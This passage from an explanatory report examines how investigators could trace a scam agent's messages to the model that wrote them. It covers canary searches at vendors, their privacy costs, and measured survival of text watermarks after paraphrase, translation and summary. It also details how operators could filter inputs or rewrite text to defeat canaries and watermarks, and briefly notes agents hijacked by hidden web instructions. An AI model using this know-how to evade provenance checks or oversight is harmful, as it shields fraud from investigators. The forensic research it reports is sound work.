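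The false-match rates are high for a busy vendor. If 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would put about 150 innocent sessions on the list alongside D's. Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter setting that requires six of nine canaries to match. It produced false matches in 0.2% of conversations, or about 20 in 10,000, but found only 79% of the marked ones. The officer could probably shorten the list by repeating the test with new canaries, since few innocent users would be active in both windows and match both times. With a lexical canary, the list would normally contain one session.

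Searching a short window takes much less computation than searching everything a vendor has stored, because the vendor searches only the sessions that were active in that window. Chocron and colleagues measured search speed only for lexical canaries, in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 web documents. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, and searching the stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. For semantic canaries, the vendor must run a classifier on every session in the window. Vendors already run similar classifiers to detect misuse, which suggests that this is feasible, but how much computation it would take for a large vendor is unknown.

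### The cost of filtering to the operator

An operator can alter the text an agent reads before that text reaches the vendor. This should also make the agent worse at its job, which is the protocol's defence against such tampering. In the hacking exercises, the agent solved 46% of challenges without a filter. With lexical canaries present, it solved 27% with a general filter and 9% with a filter aimed at the canaries.

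Filtering semantic canaries had a similar effect. The agent's success rate fell from 39% to 17% in runs with six canaries, and from 31% to 9% in runs with seven. Both starting rates were below 46%, which suggests that the canaries themselves made the challenges harder. The detection rates in the table come from tests with five canaries, so these runs don't show how much performance an operator would lose for a given drop in detection.

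The evidence for conversations is less direct. In the test with nine canaries, targeted rewriting more than doubled the length of messages and removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers. Chocron and colleagues measured this loss of content but not whether it made the agent less persuasive. A scam agent might still succeed without a quarter of the numbers in a victim's message, especially if most of them are unrelated to money.

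An operator who knew the list and the matching rule could prevent every match by refusing input, but would have to refuse much of it. At the strict setting for conversations, the operator would have to discard 84% of ordinary ones, which would seriously harm a scam that depends on answering as many people as possible. The figures were 46% for web pages and 43% for hacking sessions.

### When canaries can't help

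The agent has to be active. If D has stopped answering by the time the victim discovers the fraud, the officer has nowhere to send a canary. A canary also fails if the agent sends messages but never reads the replies.

The model has to run at a vendor, which rules out self-hosted agents. The vendor must cooperate by keeping the agent's inputs, connecting each session to an account, searching honestly, and keeping the request secret from the operator. Some vendors may have no logs to search. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that cloud providers were offering some customers language models without logging, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A canary search could still succeed within those 72 hours, but a search for the original letter months later could not.

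A successful search finds the account behind the agent that read the canary, which is D in the example. If the operator also uses models A and B to translate and answer the victim's replies, the canary may reach their vendors too, and the officer could find several accounts. But this would show only that those accounts are handling replies now, not that A wrote the original letter.

The account holder may not be the culprit either. If hidden instructions on a web page have hijacked an honest company's agent, the canary will lead investigators to that company. The vendor can still stop the agent, but the police would have to look elsewhere for the person who planted the instructions.

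### Privacy

If agents carry IDs everywhere, companies could use the IDs to follow people across services, much as they use cookies. As agents handle more of a person's daily business, records of the agents' actions reveal more of what that person does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) adds that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers, and that criminals could use leaked records to pick out valuable targets.

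Supporters reply that IDs don't have to be universal or reveal a name. Services could require them only for consequential actions, such as large payments or contacting strangers, and an intermediary could release names only for legitimate purposes. Agents could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact, such as that the agent has a verified owner, without revealing anything else. Otsuka and colleagues object that such proofs hide the contents of a credential but not when and where an agent used it. Investigators need to link those uses to each other, but privacy requires keeping them unlinked, and Otsuka and colleagues found no system that achieves both.

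Canaries avoid this constant disclosure. Nobody has to register an agent, and a vendor searches only after someone reports harm. Chocron and colleagues would have vendors accept search requests only from authenticated authorities, limit how many they accept, and log them for auditors. The vendor runs the search internally, so the authority doesn't see unrelated conversations. The vendor's staff or a court would review a match before anyone acted on it.

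The vendor would still be searching the conversations of everyone active at the time, and the 150 innocent users in the earlier calculation would come under suspicion. With semantic canaries, an authority could also use the protocol to search for people by mood or topic, because a request to find sessions in which a user sounds anxious and mentions a particular subject would look the same whether or not the police had planted those properties. To prevent this, the vendor or a court would need evidence that the authority had sent the canary to a suspect agent, such as a copy filed with the court beforehand.

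## How much of a watermark survives paraphrase, translation and summary

Logs, agent IDs and canaries help only if someone kept a record or is willing to search for one. Without such help, the police officer in the running example has only D's messages. Model A's watermark can then lead her to A only if enough of it remains after B has translated the letter and C has shortened it. Any watermarks B and C add would point to them instead.

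### Why rewriting weakens a token watermark

The red-green watermark and SynthID-Text both influence the choice of each token. A rewriter without A's key chooses its tokens without that influence, so they match the key only as often as expected by chance. If A's letter promises "guaranteed monthly returns" and a paraphraser changes "guaranteed" to "assured", the new word is no more likely to be green than a word in unmarked text.

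The change also affects the next word, "monthly", although the paraphrase kept it. When A wrote the letter, the software used "guaranteed" to decide which tokens would be green in the next position. The detector has only the paraphrase, so it uses "assured" and gets a different green list. "Monthly" may have been green in the letter, but whether it is green now is a matter of chance.

Suppose the detector looks back at h tokens, and a rewriter changes a share ε (epsilon) of all tokens at random. A token still counts as evidence only if it and the h tokens before it all survive, so the share of the signal that remains is about

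(1 − ε)^(h + 1).

If the rewriter changes 30% of the tokens, 49% of the signal remains in the red-green scheme described earlier (h = 1) and 17% in SynthID-Text (h = 4). If it changes half, the figures are 25% and 3%. Real rewriters often change whole phrases and leave others alone, which preserves more of the signal than changing the same number of tokens at random.

Experiments in *ChainMark* (2026) support the formula for h = 1. A model translated 300 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back, producing 1,200 rewrites. The surviving share of the z-score was at least (1 − ε)² throughout, so the formula seems to give a lower limit. In a further test, about a quarter of the z-score survived translation into Chinese and back, which by the same formula implies that the translator changed roughly half the tokens or more.

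A shorter context therefore makes a watermark more robust. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contexts of one, two and four tokens in a red-green scheme that lets an outsider check a text without showing it to the vendor. After GPT-5.6 Luna paraphrased the texts, those with a one-token context were the easiest to tell from unmarked text, while those with a four-token context were almost indistinguishable from it. However, a shorter context also makes it easier for outsiders to work out which tokens are green.

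A vendor could use one fixed green list for every position, so that changing a word would affect only that word's score. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (2026) cites a proof that the number of edits needed to escape detection then grows in proportion to the length of the text, provided the model had enough freedom in choosing its words. This helps protect against light editing, but it helps less against paraphrase, which also makes more changes in a longer text, or translation, which changes nearly everything.

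### Up to five rewrites

Ameen and colleagues measured how much of a watermark is lost over successive rewrites. Their 1,605 texts were about 300 tokens long and carried a red-green watermark with γ = 0.25. Four open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, rewrote every text in five styles: paraphrased, more conversational, simpler, more academic, and summarised then expanded again. Each model applied each style up to five times in succession, producing 160,500 rewritten texts in total.

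In *Chainwash*, detection fell from 87.9% before rewriting to between 14% and 41% after one rewrite, depending on the model and the style. After five rewrites, the average for each model was in the low teens. The 4.86% given in the abstract is for the most damaging combination of model and style. The detector has a 5% false-positive rate, so it would flag about that much text even if no watermark remained.

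The first rewrite lowered the average share of green tokens from 0.374 to 0.282, which removed 74% of the excess over the 0.25 expected by chance. Two more rewrites brought the loss to 85%, and the fourth and fifth added about one percentage point. Whether any model rewrote the text therefore matters more to an investigator than how many did.

The choice of rewriter had a less consistent effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter model often removed about as much of the watermark as a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The style of rewriting made a large difference for one model, Gemma. After five conversational rewrites, the detector still flagged at least a third of Gemma's texts, compared with about 5% after five paraphrases.

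Three features of the experiment make it hard to apply these figures directly to A's letter. Ameen and colleagues set the watermark's strength δ to 3, while its designers had used 4 and detected the watermark in over 99% of unaltered texts. More of a stronger watermark might survive rewriting. The texts also came from a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks, not necessarily from left to right. The detector is close to the ordinary red-green test, but the method of adding the watermark differs. Finally, each chain used the same model and style at every step, whereas in the running example B translates and C summarises.

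### How much text would make up for the loss

A longer text can compensate for a weaker signal, because z grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The 300-token letter in the earlier example, with a green share of 0.374, had a z of about 5. If rewriting leaves a share r of the excess green tokens, z falls to r times its original value at the same length. The investigator then needs 1/r² times as much text to restore the original z.

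The table applies this to the average losses in *Chainwash*. A z of 1.64 corresponds to the 5% false-positive rate in that experiment, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues used the stricter threshold of 4.

| Rewrites | Signal left | z at 300 tokens | Tokens needed for z = 1.64 | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0 | 33 | 200 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.3 | 490 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.7 | 1,500 | 8,600 |
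| 5 | 14% | 0.7 | 1,700 | 10,000 |

After five rewrites, the investigator would need about 1,700 tokens of rewritten text for the average score to reach the 5% threshold, and about half of texts of that length would still fall short. The stricter threshold would require about 10,000 tokens, or more than 30 letters.

These figures assume that all the text came from A, that the tokens are independent, that every part of a long text keeps the same share of the signal, and that A's letter loses as much of it as an average text in the experiment. In principle, 34 of D's messages at 50 tokens each would supply 1,700 tokens, if their wording differed.

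Some evidence suggests that longer text helps detection in practice. Ameen and colleagues report that the designers of the watermark they tested found that detection partly recovered after paraphrasing and translation if the text was long enough. *SemTrace* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies of moderate rewriting.

Luan and colleagues obtained less encouraging results. Their detector identified 99.4% of unaltered 200-token texts at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. After GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-5.6 Luna had paraphrased the texts, it identified fewer than 10%, even at a looser false-positive rate of one in 100. One competing scheme with a learned detector did best on short extracts of the text that Luna had paraphrased, and its detection rate approached zero as the extracts grew longer. None of the schemes they tested was reliable after paraphrasing, though several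 still worked well after a program had replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms.

### Detection at a stricter threshold

A 5% false-positive rate is too high for most investigations. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate, using a watermark for open-weight models. The developer trains the watermark into the model's weights before release, so someone running the model privately can't avoid it just by switching software. This addresses the largest gap in watermarking, at least for models whose developers choose to include such a watermark.

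The detector for the new watermark flagged 92% of 200-token texts before rewriting, 32% after one paraphrase and 17% after three. Detection of a red-green watermark trained into the same model fell from 83% to 25% and then 12%. Fine-tuning the model on new data also weakened both watermarks. After 1,500 steps on mathematics, the detection rate without any paraphrasing was 17% for the new watermark and 8% for the red-green one.

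Dividing the true-positive rate by the false-positive rate shows roughly how strongly a flag indicates a watermark. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, a flag was 32 times as likely for a watermarked text that a model had paraphrased once as for an unwatermarked text, and 17 times as likely after three paraphrases. In *Chainwash*, the ratio after five rewrites was less than three on average.

A ratio of 32 could help an investigator who already has other reasons to suspect A, but it would not be enough for screening. If the messaging company checked 10,000 messages, 100 of which were marked texts that a model had paraphrased once, it would correctly flag 32 and wrongly flag 99.

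A negative result would be weak evidence that A was not involved, because the detector misses 68% of marked texts after one paraphrase. Luan and colleagues give the same warning about their own detector.

Short texts need a separate detection threshold. Xue and colleagues tested a detector on one small model. With a threshold set on 200-token texts, it wrongly flagged 8.2% of unmarked 50-token texts and 22.4% of unmarked 25-token texts. Setting a threshold for each length reduced these rates to about 1% or less, but the detector then found only 71.5% of marked 50-token texts and 30% of marked 25-token texts. None of these texts had been rewritten, so D's short messages would have this disadvantage in addition to the losses from translation and summary.

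### Translation

Translation replaces nearly all of the original tokens. The fake company's name may survive, and a name several tokens long would still contain a little evidence of the watermark.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, tested this directly. Two open models responded to 500 English prompts with 200-token texts, and GPT-3.5 translated the responses into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. For each text, they compared the strength of the watermark before translation, S, with its strength afterwards, Ŝ. For the red-green watermark, S is the z-score. The average relative change,

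|Ŝ − S| / |S|,

was 93% for one model and 90% for the other. If that change was all loss, a z of 5 would fall to about 0.5 or less.

The strength of a text's watermark before translation also barely predicted its strength afterwards. The correlation was 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for the other, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. So most of the strength that remained was probably chance variation. French and German, which share many words with English, did not preserve the watermark better than Chinese and Japanese.

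One response is to make the watermark depend on meaning instead of exact tokens. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. The software can choose similar green lists after passages with similar meanings, so that rewording a passage changes the next list less. It can also put words with similar meanings on the same list, so that a synonym or translation is more likely to be on the same list as the word it replaces.

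He and colleagues tested a watermark of the first kind, called SIR. It did somewhat better than the red-green one, with relative changes of 90% and 84% and correlations of 0.28 and 0.21. They then added the second idea by grouping words that mean the same thing in different languages, so that "overcast" and its Portuguese translation, for example, would always have the same colour. This substantially improved detection after translation, although they acknowledge that the method has limitations.

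Many newer studies test a round trip, in which a model translates the text into another language and back. A watermark survives this more easily than one-way translation, since many of the original words return. In *SAMark*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini for the round trip and allowed 1% false positives. Across two models and two collections of text, the detectors found 54% to 67% of texts with red-green watermarks and 13% to 53% of those with SynthID watermarks. These rates are much higher than the results in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* would suggest for one-way translation, but they don't describe the police officer's case, because nobody has translated the Portuguese text back.

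The models in the 2024 experiment are old, and translators have improved since. Better translation probably doesn't help the watermark, because even a perfect translator would choose its Portuguese words without A's key. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text works about equally well across languages, but their finding is about text that a marked model writes in each language, so it applies to B's mark in the Portuguese letter and not to A's. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) adds that testing only in English can hide difficulties, because languages differ in how they form words and how software divides them into tokens.

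### Summary

Summaries have received much less attention. Xue et al., Luan et al. and Huo et al. report detection rates after paraphrasing, but their main experiments don't include a plain summary. The closest test is the summarise-and-expand style in *Chainwash*. After five rounds, between 74% and 83% of all the texts had gone from flagged to unflagged, depending on the model. The range for paraphrasing was 78% to 83%, so summarising and expanding was about as damaging as paraphrasing.

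The models in that test expanded the text again, so the test leaves out one of the main effects of a summary, the loss of length. C's summary stays short. If C reduced a 300-token letter to 60 tokens, and 26% of the signal remained in each token, z would fall from 5 to about 0.6. Rewriting would reduce z by a factor of about four, and the shorter length would reduce it by a further factor of 2.2. The investigator would need eight such summaries with different wording for the average score to reach even the 5% threshold.

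*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what happens to sentence-level watermarks when sentences are deleted at random and the rest are left unchanged. Deleting 20% of the sentences reduced detection of SemStamp, an earlier sentence-level watermark, from about 91% to around 50% at a 5% false-positive rate. The paper's own method handled deletions of 20% to 40% better, but became noticeably weaker when half the sentences were deleted. C would probably delete more than half of the letter and also reword the rest.

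### Watermarks in the meaning of sentences

Sentence-level watermarks try to exploit the fact that meaning survives rewriting better than wording. SemStamp, from 2024, resembles the red-green method but uses sentences in place of tokens:

1. The software computes an embedding of each possible next sentence and treats it as a point in space.
2. Randomly placed boundaries divide the space into regions.
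3. A secret key and the previous sentence determine which regions are green.
4. The language model keeps generating candidate sentences until one falls in a green region.

The detector counts the sentences that fall in green regions. A paraphrased sentence usually stays close in meaning to the original, so it often remains in the same region even if every word is new.

Li and colleagues found that SemStamp's watermark survives much better when a paraphraser handles one sentence at a time. On a set of texts about books, the detection rate fell from 91% to 71% when sentences were paraphrased one by one, and to 22% when GPT-3.5 rewrote each text as a whole. GPT-3.5 often split long sentences and merged short ones. As with tokens, changing one sentence also changes the green regions for the next, so a single split can spoil the evidence from sentences that the paraphraser hardly touched.

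AliMark avoids this by giving every sentence its own block of a secret sequence of zeros and ones. The model produces 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software turns the meaning of each candidate into eight bits, using eight secret directions in the embedding space. Each bit is 1 or 0 depending on which side of that direction's dividing boundary the candidate lies. The software then picks a candidate whose bits best match the next block of the sequence.

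The detector turns each sentence of the suspicious text back into bits and looks for the alignment with the secret sequence that needs the fewest corrections. It can skip a block if a sentence is missing. It also tries merging neighbouring sentences and splitting each sentence in the middle, in case this restores the original structure.

After a GPT-3.5 paraphrase, Li and colleagues detected between 44% and 67% of AliMark texts at a 5% false-positive rate, depending on the model and the texts. They detected 14% to 22% of SemStamp texts and at most 1% of texts with the red-green watermark. That 1% is below the 5% expected from a detector with no signal, possibly because the threshold was set on human writing and GPT-3.5's paraphrases score lower.

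SAMark removes the dependence on sentence order. For each response, the software picks a secret combination of sides of boundaries in the embedding space and tries to keep every sentence on those sides. It favors sentences far from the boundaries, because a small change in meaning is less likely to carry them across. The detector checks whether the sentences tend to fall on the same sides more often than chance would explain, so it doesn't matter if a paraphraser rearranges them.

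Huo and colleagues compared SAMark with other watermarks after a lighter and a heavier paraphrase by GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the percentage of texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate, with the range across two models and two collections of text.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Lighter paraphrase | Heavier paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 99–100 | 24–44 | 10–25 |
| Red-green | 100 | 56–78 | 27–46 |
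| SemStamp | 95–97 | 29–50 | 17–40 |
| SAMark | 94–99 | 78–93 | 73–90 |

SAMark also survived the round-trip translation in 82% to 88% of cases. *DenMark* (2026) describes a semantic watermark for diffusion models. When texts from the same model that Ameen and colleagues used were translated into another language and back, its detector found about 95% of them, again at a 1% false positive rate. So the large losses in *Chainwash* are not inevitable for diffusion models.

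SynthID, which Google and Anthropic use in some form, did worst in the table. Its longer context is a likely reason. Huo and colleagues tested the open-source version, whose settings may differ from those Google and Anthropic use.

*AliMark* reports almost no detection of the red-green watermark after one paraphrase, while *SAMark* reports 78%, even though it allowed fewer false positives. The experiments used different models, paraphrasers and texts, so a vendor's claim that its watermark survives paraphrasing means little without these details. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is also unclear which method is more robust.

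Sentence-level marks take a lot of computation because the model generates many candidate sentences and discards most of them. SAMark generated about 47 tokens for each one it kept and took 0.22 seconds per token, compared with about 0.04 for SynthID. A vendor would have to do this extra computation for every response to trace a few. SemStamp's search for a suitable sentence can also fail. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* reports that for 2.1% of sentences, SemStamp had found no suitable candidate after 100 attempts and had to accept the last one.

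The gains may not carry over to the running example either. The main experiments in *AliMark* and *SAMark* include no one-way translation, summary or repeated rewriting by different models. To test B's Portuguese, a detector would need an embedding model that places a Portuguese sentence very close to its English original. He and colleagues had to make a similar change to SIR, whose embedding model understood only English. A sentence-level detector would also have few sentences to count, since a 300-token letter has only about 12 and one of D's messages might have two.

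*SemTrace* puts the signal in facts, which Zeng's relay experiments showed survive rewriting even better. Each bit of its signature is a choice between two factual alternatives, and the detector checks which one a later text supports. But SemTrace is meant for people who want to know whether a language model has used their documents. A vendor could hardly use it to watermark its model's output, because that would mean varying the facts in its customers' letters.

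### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that no watermark, however well designed, can withstand every attacker if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good response to the original prompt, and to make small random changes that keep the quality high with at least some minimum probability.

An attacker who can alter a marked text and judge the quality of the result could keep changing the text, rejecting any version that was worse than required. Eventually the text would be close to a random choice from all the good responses to that prompt, whichever response the attacker had started with. The detector would therefore flag it about as rarely as it flags unmarked text. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works, and the argument applies to watermarks in meaning as well as in tokens.

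*Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem with the added condition that small changes can lead from any good response to any other without passing through bad ones. It also derives that an attacker who insists on a result of at least median quality can succeed at only about half the best achievable rate.

The theorem measures quality against the prompt, not against the original text, so random changes could turn A's letter into a quite different investment letter. If the fraud depends on a particular company name and payment details, the operator has to keep them, and investigators can still search for them after the watermark is gone.

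Supporters of watermarking can reply that most rewriting differs from this attack. B translates the letter once, because the recipients read Portuguese, and doesn't keep changing it until the watermark is gone. The theorem doesn't establish how much of a watermark survives a single translation or paraphrase, so it doesn't conflict with the high detection rates for SAMark and DenMark. The reply is weaker for the token watermarks now in use. In *Chainwash*, models that had no access to the detector and were following ordinary rewriting instructions removed about three quarters of the signal in the first rewrite.

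## Whether a recovered signal names the originator or the last rewriter

A rewriter can add its own watermark while removing the originator's. If model B watermarks its Portuguese translation, a detector with B's key will probably find B's mark, while a detector with A's key may find nothing. These results would not show which model invented the company.

### What a positive result proves

Claude's mark covers text it has translated or heavily edited as well as text it has written. Anthropic acknowledges that a positive result therefore means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and warns that someone may have changed the text afterwards or combined it with other material. For example, Claude could have written a harmless letter to which a person later added a promise of 12% monthly returns.

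Suppose B is Claude and the Portuguese letter tests positive. Claude may have written the scheme or translated it, and in both cases it chose every word. The two explanations therefore predict the result about equally well:

P(positive | B wrote the scheme) / P(positive | B translated it) ≈ 1.

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds. If the officer thought before the test that B was as likely to have translated the letter as to have written it, she should still think so afterwards. A translator has less freedom than a writer, so its mark may be slightly weaker, but predictable wording also weakens the mark in a letter. B's log of its input would show whether it translated the letter or wrote it.

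An investigator also can't tell from the strength of a mark how much of a text the model wrote. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, its changes may be too few to detect. But a smaller contribution to a longer text can leave an equally strong mark. With the red-green watermark described earlier, the z-score is about 5 both for a 300-token letter that a model wrote entirely and for a 1,200-token letter in which the model chose half the words and copied the rest. An investigator can adjust for length, but would also need to know how much choice the model had at each word.

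Innocent users can produce marked text too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that communications staff who use Claude to clean up or translate their own press releases could give them an AI signature. A publisher might even mark its own text on purpose. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes marking existing documents by having a watermarked model rephrase them, which works well on books and Wikipedia articles. A mark therefore isn't evidence that a model supplied any of the content.

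Anthropic also says that replacing every word removes the mark, and that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable if authorship depends on the wording. In the fraud case, though, that view would mean that A had no part in the messages on the victim's phone, even though A invented the company they advertise.

Sometimes a text might contain both A's mark and B's. However, *Lost in Overlap* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that overlapping watermarks generally compete, making one easier to detect and the other harder. The survey *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests putting different marks in the title, abstract and body to keep them apart. That wouldn't help with the letter, because B translates all of it. Even if the officer found both marks, she might not be able to tell which model came first.

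### ByteMark

Finding any mark usually requires guessing which model to test for. Token watermarks depend on a model's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, which varies between models. Qwen2.5 treats "watermark" as one token, Pythia divides it into two, and TinyLlama into three. A detector with the wrong tokenizer will therefore look for the wrong pattern.

In *ByteMark*, Wang and Li (2026) changed the detector's tokenizer but left the marked texts alone. At a 1% false-positive rate, the red-green detector found 99.6% of the texts with the right tokenizer and about 1.5% with a wrong one, little better than chance. SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 100% to 0.6%. Similarly, detectors for sentence-level watermarks found more than 90% of marked texts with the right embedding model, but only 4 to 9% on average with a replacement.

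ByteMark avoids this by using bytes, the units in which computers store text. Almost all websites use the same encoding, UTF-8, so an investigator can recover the bytes without knowing which model wrote the text. While a model writes, the software does the following:

1. For each possible next byte, it combines that byte with the eight before it and a secret key to produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks random.
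2. It averages the scores of the bytes in each candidate token.
3. It adds 2 to the logits of the quarter of tokens with the highest averages.

To test a text, someone with the key recalculates the scores, counting repeated combinations of bytes only once. Unmarked text should average 0.5. For m scores with an average of ū,

z = √(12m) × (ū − 0.5).

The median z was 4.81 in a sample of 50 marked texts and 0.12 in 50 human texts. The marked texts had about 417 distinct scores each, and at that length a z of 4.81 requires an average score of only 0.568. In the main tests, ByteMark found more than 99% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

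Wang and Li then had three small models from different families take turns continuing a text, each writing up to 100 tokens per turn with the same key. One ByteMark detector found the signal in all three parts, while a red-green detector found it only in the part written by the model whose tokenizer it used. But every model's words stayed in this text, whereas B replaced A's words.

In a separate experiment, Wang and Li gave watermarked texts to three rewriters and measured how well the detector could separate the results from human writing. The table shows the probability that a watermarked text would score higher than a human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

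| Watermark | Rewriter adds the mark again? | Parrot | DIPPER | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteMark | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ByteMark | No | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Red-green | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SynthID-Text | No | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The near-perfect results in the first row come from participating rewriters, and they measure the new mark rather than what remains of the old one. When the rewriter didn't participate, ByteMark survived slightly less well than the red-green watermark. These figures also look better than detection rates would, because a detector can rank most marked texts above human ones and still miss many of them at a strict threshold. None of the rewriters translated the texts into another language.

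ByteMark is convenient, but it requires all participating vendors to share one key. A positive result therefore shows that a participating model chose the words, but not which one. The Portuguese letter would test positive if A and B both participated, if only B did, or if B had written the scheme itself. With twenty participating vendors, the officer would still have twenty companies to ask. Sharing the key also makes a leak more likely, and a leak from one vendor would expose everyone's watermark.

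Vendors could use the same method with separate keys. A match would then usually identify the last rewriter's vendor rather than the originator's, and the officer would have to test each key in turn.

### Marks that carry history forward

For a watermark in the final text to identify A reliably, B would have to include A's identity in its own mark. Chang and Echizen (2025), in *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance*, designed a system that does this. Their "chronicle" is an ordered list of agent numbers, with zeros for steps that haven't happened yet. If A, B, C and D are agents 1 to 4, it would work like this:

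1. A writes the English letter with a mark that stands for 1-0-0-0.
2. The software recovers that chronicle from the English text and adds B's number. B then writes the Portuguese letter with a mark for 1-2-0-0.
3. C's summary carries 1-2-3-0, and D's messages carry 1-2-3-4.

Each possible chronicle has its own list of about half the vocabulary. While an agent writes, the software adds δ to the logits of the tokens on the current chronicle's list. To recover a chronicle, the decoder counts how many of the text's tokens are on each list and picks the list with the most.

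Earlier entries can survive even if a rewriter replaces every word, because the software writes the whole history again at each step. This depends on every rewriter taking part. If B doesn't, A's entry disappears along with A's words. The decoder also always picks the best match, so it can't report that a text contains no chronicle. C's software would then recover an essentially random history from B's translation and copy it into the summary. An investigator could get a clear record that named the wrong agent. A minimum score for accepting a chronicle would reduce this risk, but the published decoder doesn't have one.

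Chang and Echizen tested the system with two to four agents and three to six steps. All the agents ran on the same one-billion-parameter Llama model. The first agent continued a paragraph by Alan Turing, and each later agent continued only what the previous one had written, in up to 150 tokens. The decoder had to recover the history from the last agent's text. With δ at 2 or 3, it was almost always right, but the text was less natural. With δ at 1, accuracy fell as the chain grew, partly because the software copied earlier mistakes into later chronicles.

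A history can therefore survive after the words that first carried it are gone. However, every agent in the experiment took part, and none paraphrased, translated or summarised text. The agents also shared a tokenizer, which models from different vendors usually don't. Scoring bytes instead of tokens might solve this, but neither Chang and Echizen nor Wang and Li tested a chronicle of this kind.

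The method also becomes harder to use with larger groups of agents, because the decoder checks every possible chronicle, and n agents and T steps give (n + 1)^T of them. The running example has 5⁴, or 625. A hundred agents and six steps would give about a trillion, so the method couldn't distinguish between a vendor's customers. D's short chat messages might not contain enough words to distinguish even 625 chronicles.

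Other designs put the identifier in an agent's actions. *AgentMark* (2026) describes a multi-bit mark, which carries a number. Twenty bits could distinguish about a million agents. The software gets the model's probability for each possible next action, then uses the identifier to help choose one without changing those probabilities overall. Rewriting a message afterwards can't change which actions the agent took. But to recover the number, an investigator needs the agent's trajectory, the logged sequence of its observations, tool calls and actions. The victim's phone contains only messages, and D's trajectory would identify D rather than A. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) lists related designs, including marks in an agent's memory, and describes it as an open question how reliably investigators can recover such marks as an agent's circumstances change.

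### Signatures in a model's activations

One experimental signature can still point to the first writer after a rewriter that adds no mark. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, put it in a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes text. While the model writes, they add a secret vector v to the activations in one of its middle layers:

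activations ← activations + αv.

The vector v is random, with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, and α controls its strength. The vector slightly changes what the model writes. When the unmodified model later processes that text, its activations tend to point in the direction of v.

Ardoin and colleagues gave different vectors to two copies of Llama 3.1 8B and trained a classifier to tell their texts apart. It identified the right copy for 99.1% of the original texts and 89.3% of the texts another model had paraphrased, compared with 50% for guessing. The paraphraser had no vector of its own, so the remaining signal identified the originator. This is encouraging, but the classifier only had to choose between two copies of one model, and the test didn't include translation. Detection also requires access to the model's activations, so only the vendor of a closed model could test whether a text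 came from it.

Paraphrasing can also make human text look as if the model wrote it. In their main robustness test, Ardoin and colleagues compared paraphrased machine text with unaltered human text. Their detector became less accurate when they paraphrased the human text too, and they conclude that a machine paraphrase of human writing can imitate the signal. Someone who put their own letter through a paraphrasing tool might therefore come under suspicion even if the suspected model never processed it.

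Watermarks with a secret key are less vulnerable to this mistake, because a paraphraser without the key can match the pattern only by chance. Paraphrasing the human text hardly affected the red-green watermark that Ardoin and colleagues used for comparison. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports a similar result for another keyed watermark. After paraphrasing, the detector flagged at most 1.1% of innocent texts but still found 34.9% of marked texts from one model and 57.0% from another. If the paraphraser has the key, as Claude would when rewording someone's letter, the mark is genuine, but it doesn't show that Claude supplied the ideas.

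Ardoin and colleagues also tested whether the activations of ordinary models, without an added vector, reveal when a text is the model's own. They trained a classifier that separated Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries from human ones with 98.0% accuracy. When they replaced Llama's summaries with ones by Ministral 3 8B, a model from a different family, accuracy was 98.7%. The classifier had apparently learned to recognise machine writing in general. An investigator who took "self-recognition" to mean recognising only Llama's writing could therefore blame Llama for something Ministral wrote.

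### Searching among many suspects

Even a reliable test produces false matches if an investigator runs it often enough. Wang and Li checked human-written texts with six candidate tokenizers, setting the false-positive rate at 1% for each. With either the red-green or the SynthID-Text detector, 5.8% of the texts triggered at least one false alarm. The formula given earlier for false matches in a vendor's database gives 5.85% for six independent tests.

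The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1% with six candidates, each test must use an error rate of 0.167%. The correction works even if the tests aren't independent, but the stricter threshold makes real marks harder to detect. The tests can't identify the true source at any threshold if it isn't among the candidates.

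The same calculation applies to suspects with separate watermark keys. The table shows how much text an investigator would need for the average z to reach the corrected threshold. It uses the red-green letter from earlier, with 37.4% green tokens, and a rewrite that leaves 26% of the signal.

| Suspects | Chance of a false match at 1% per test | Corrected threshold for z | Tokens needed, original text | Tokens needed, one rewrite |
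|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 66 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 5.9% | 2.94 | 105 | 1,600 |
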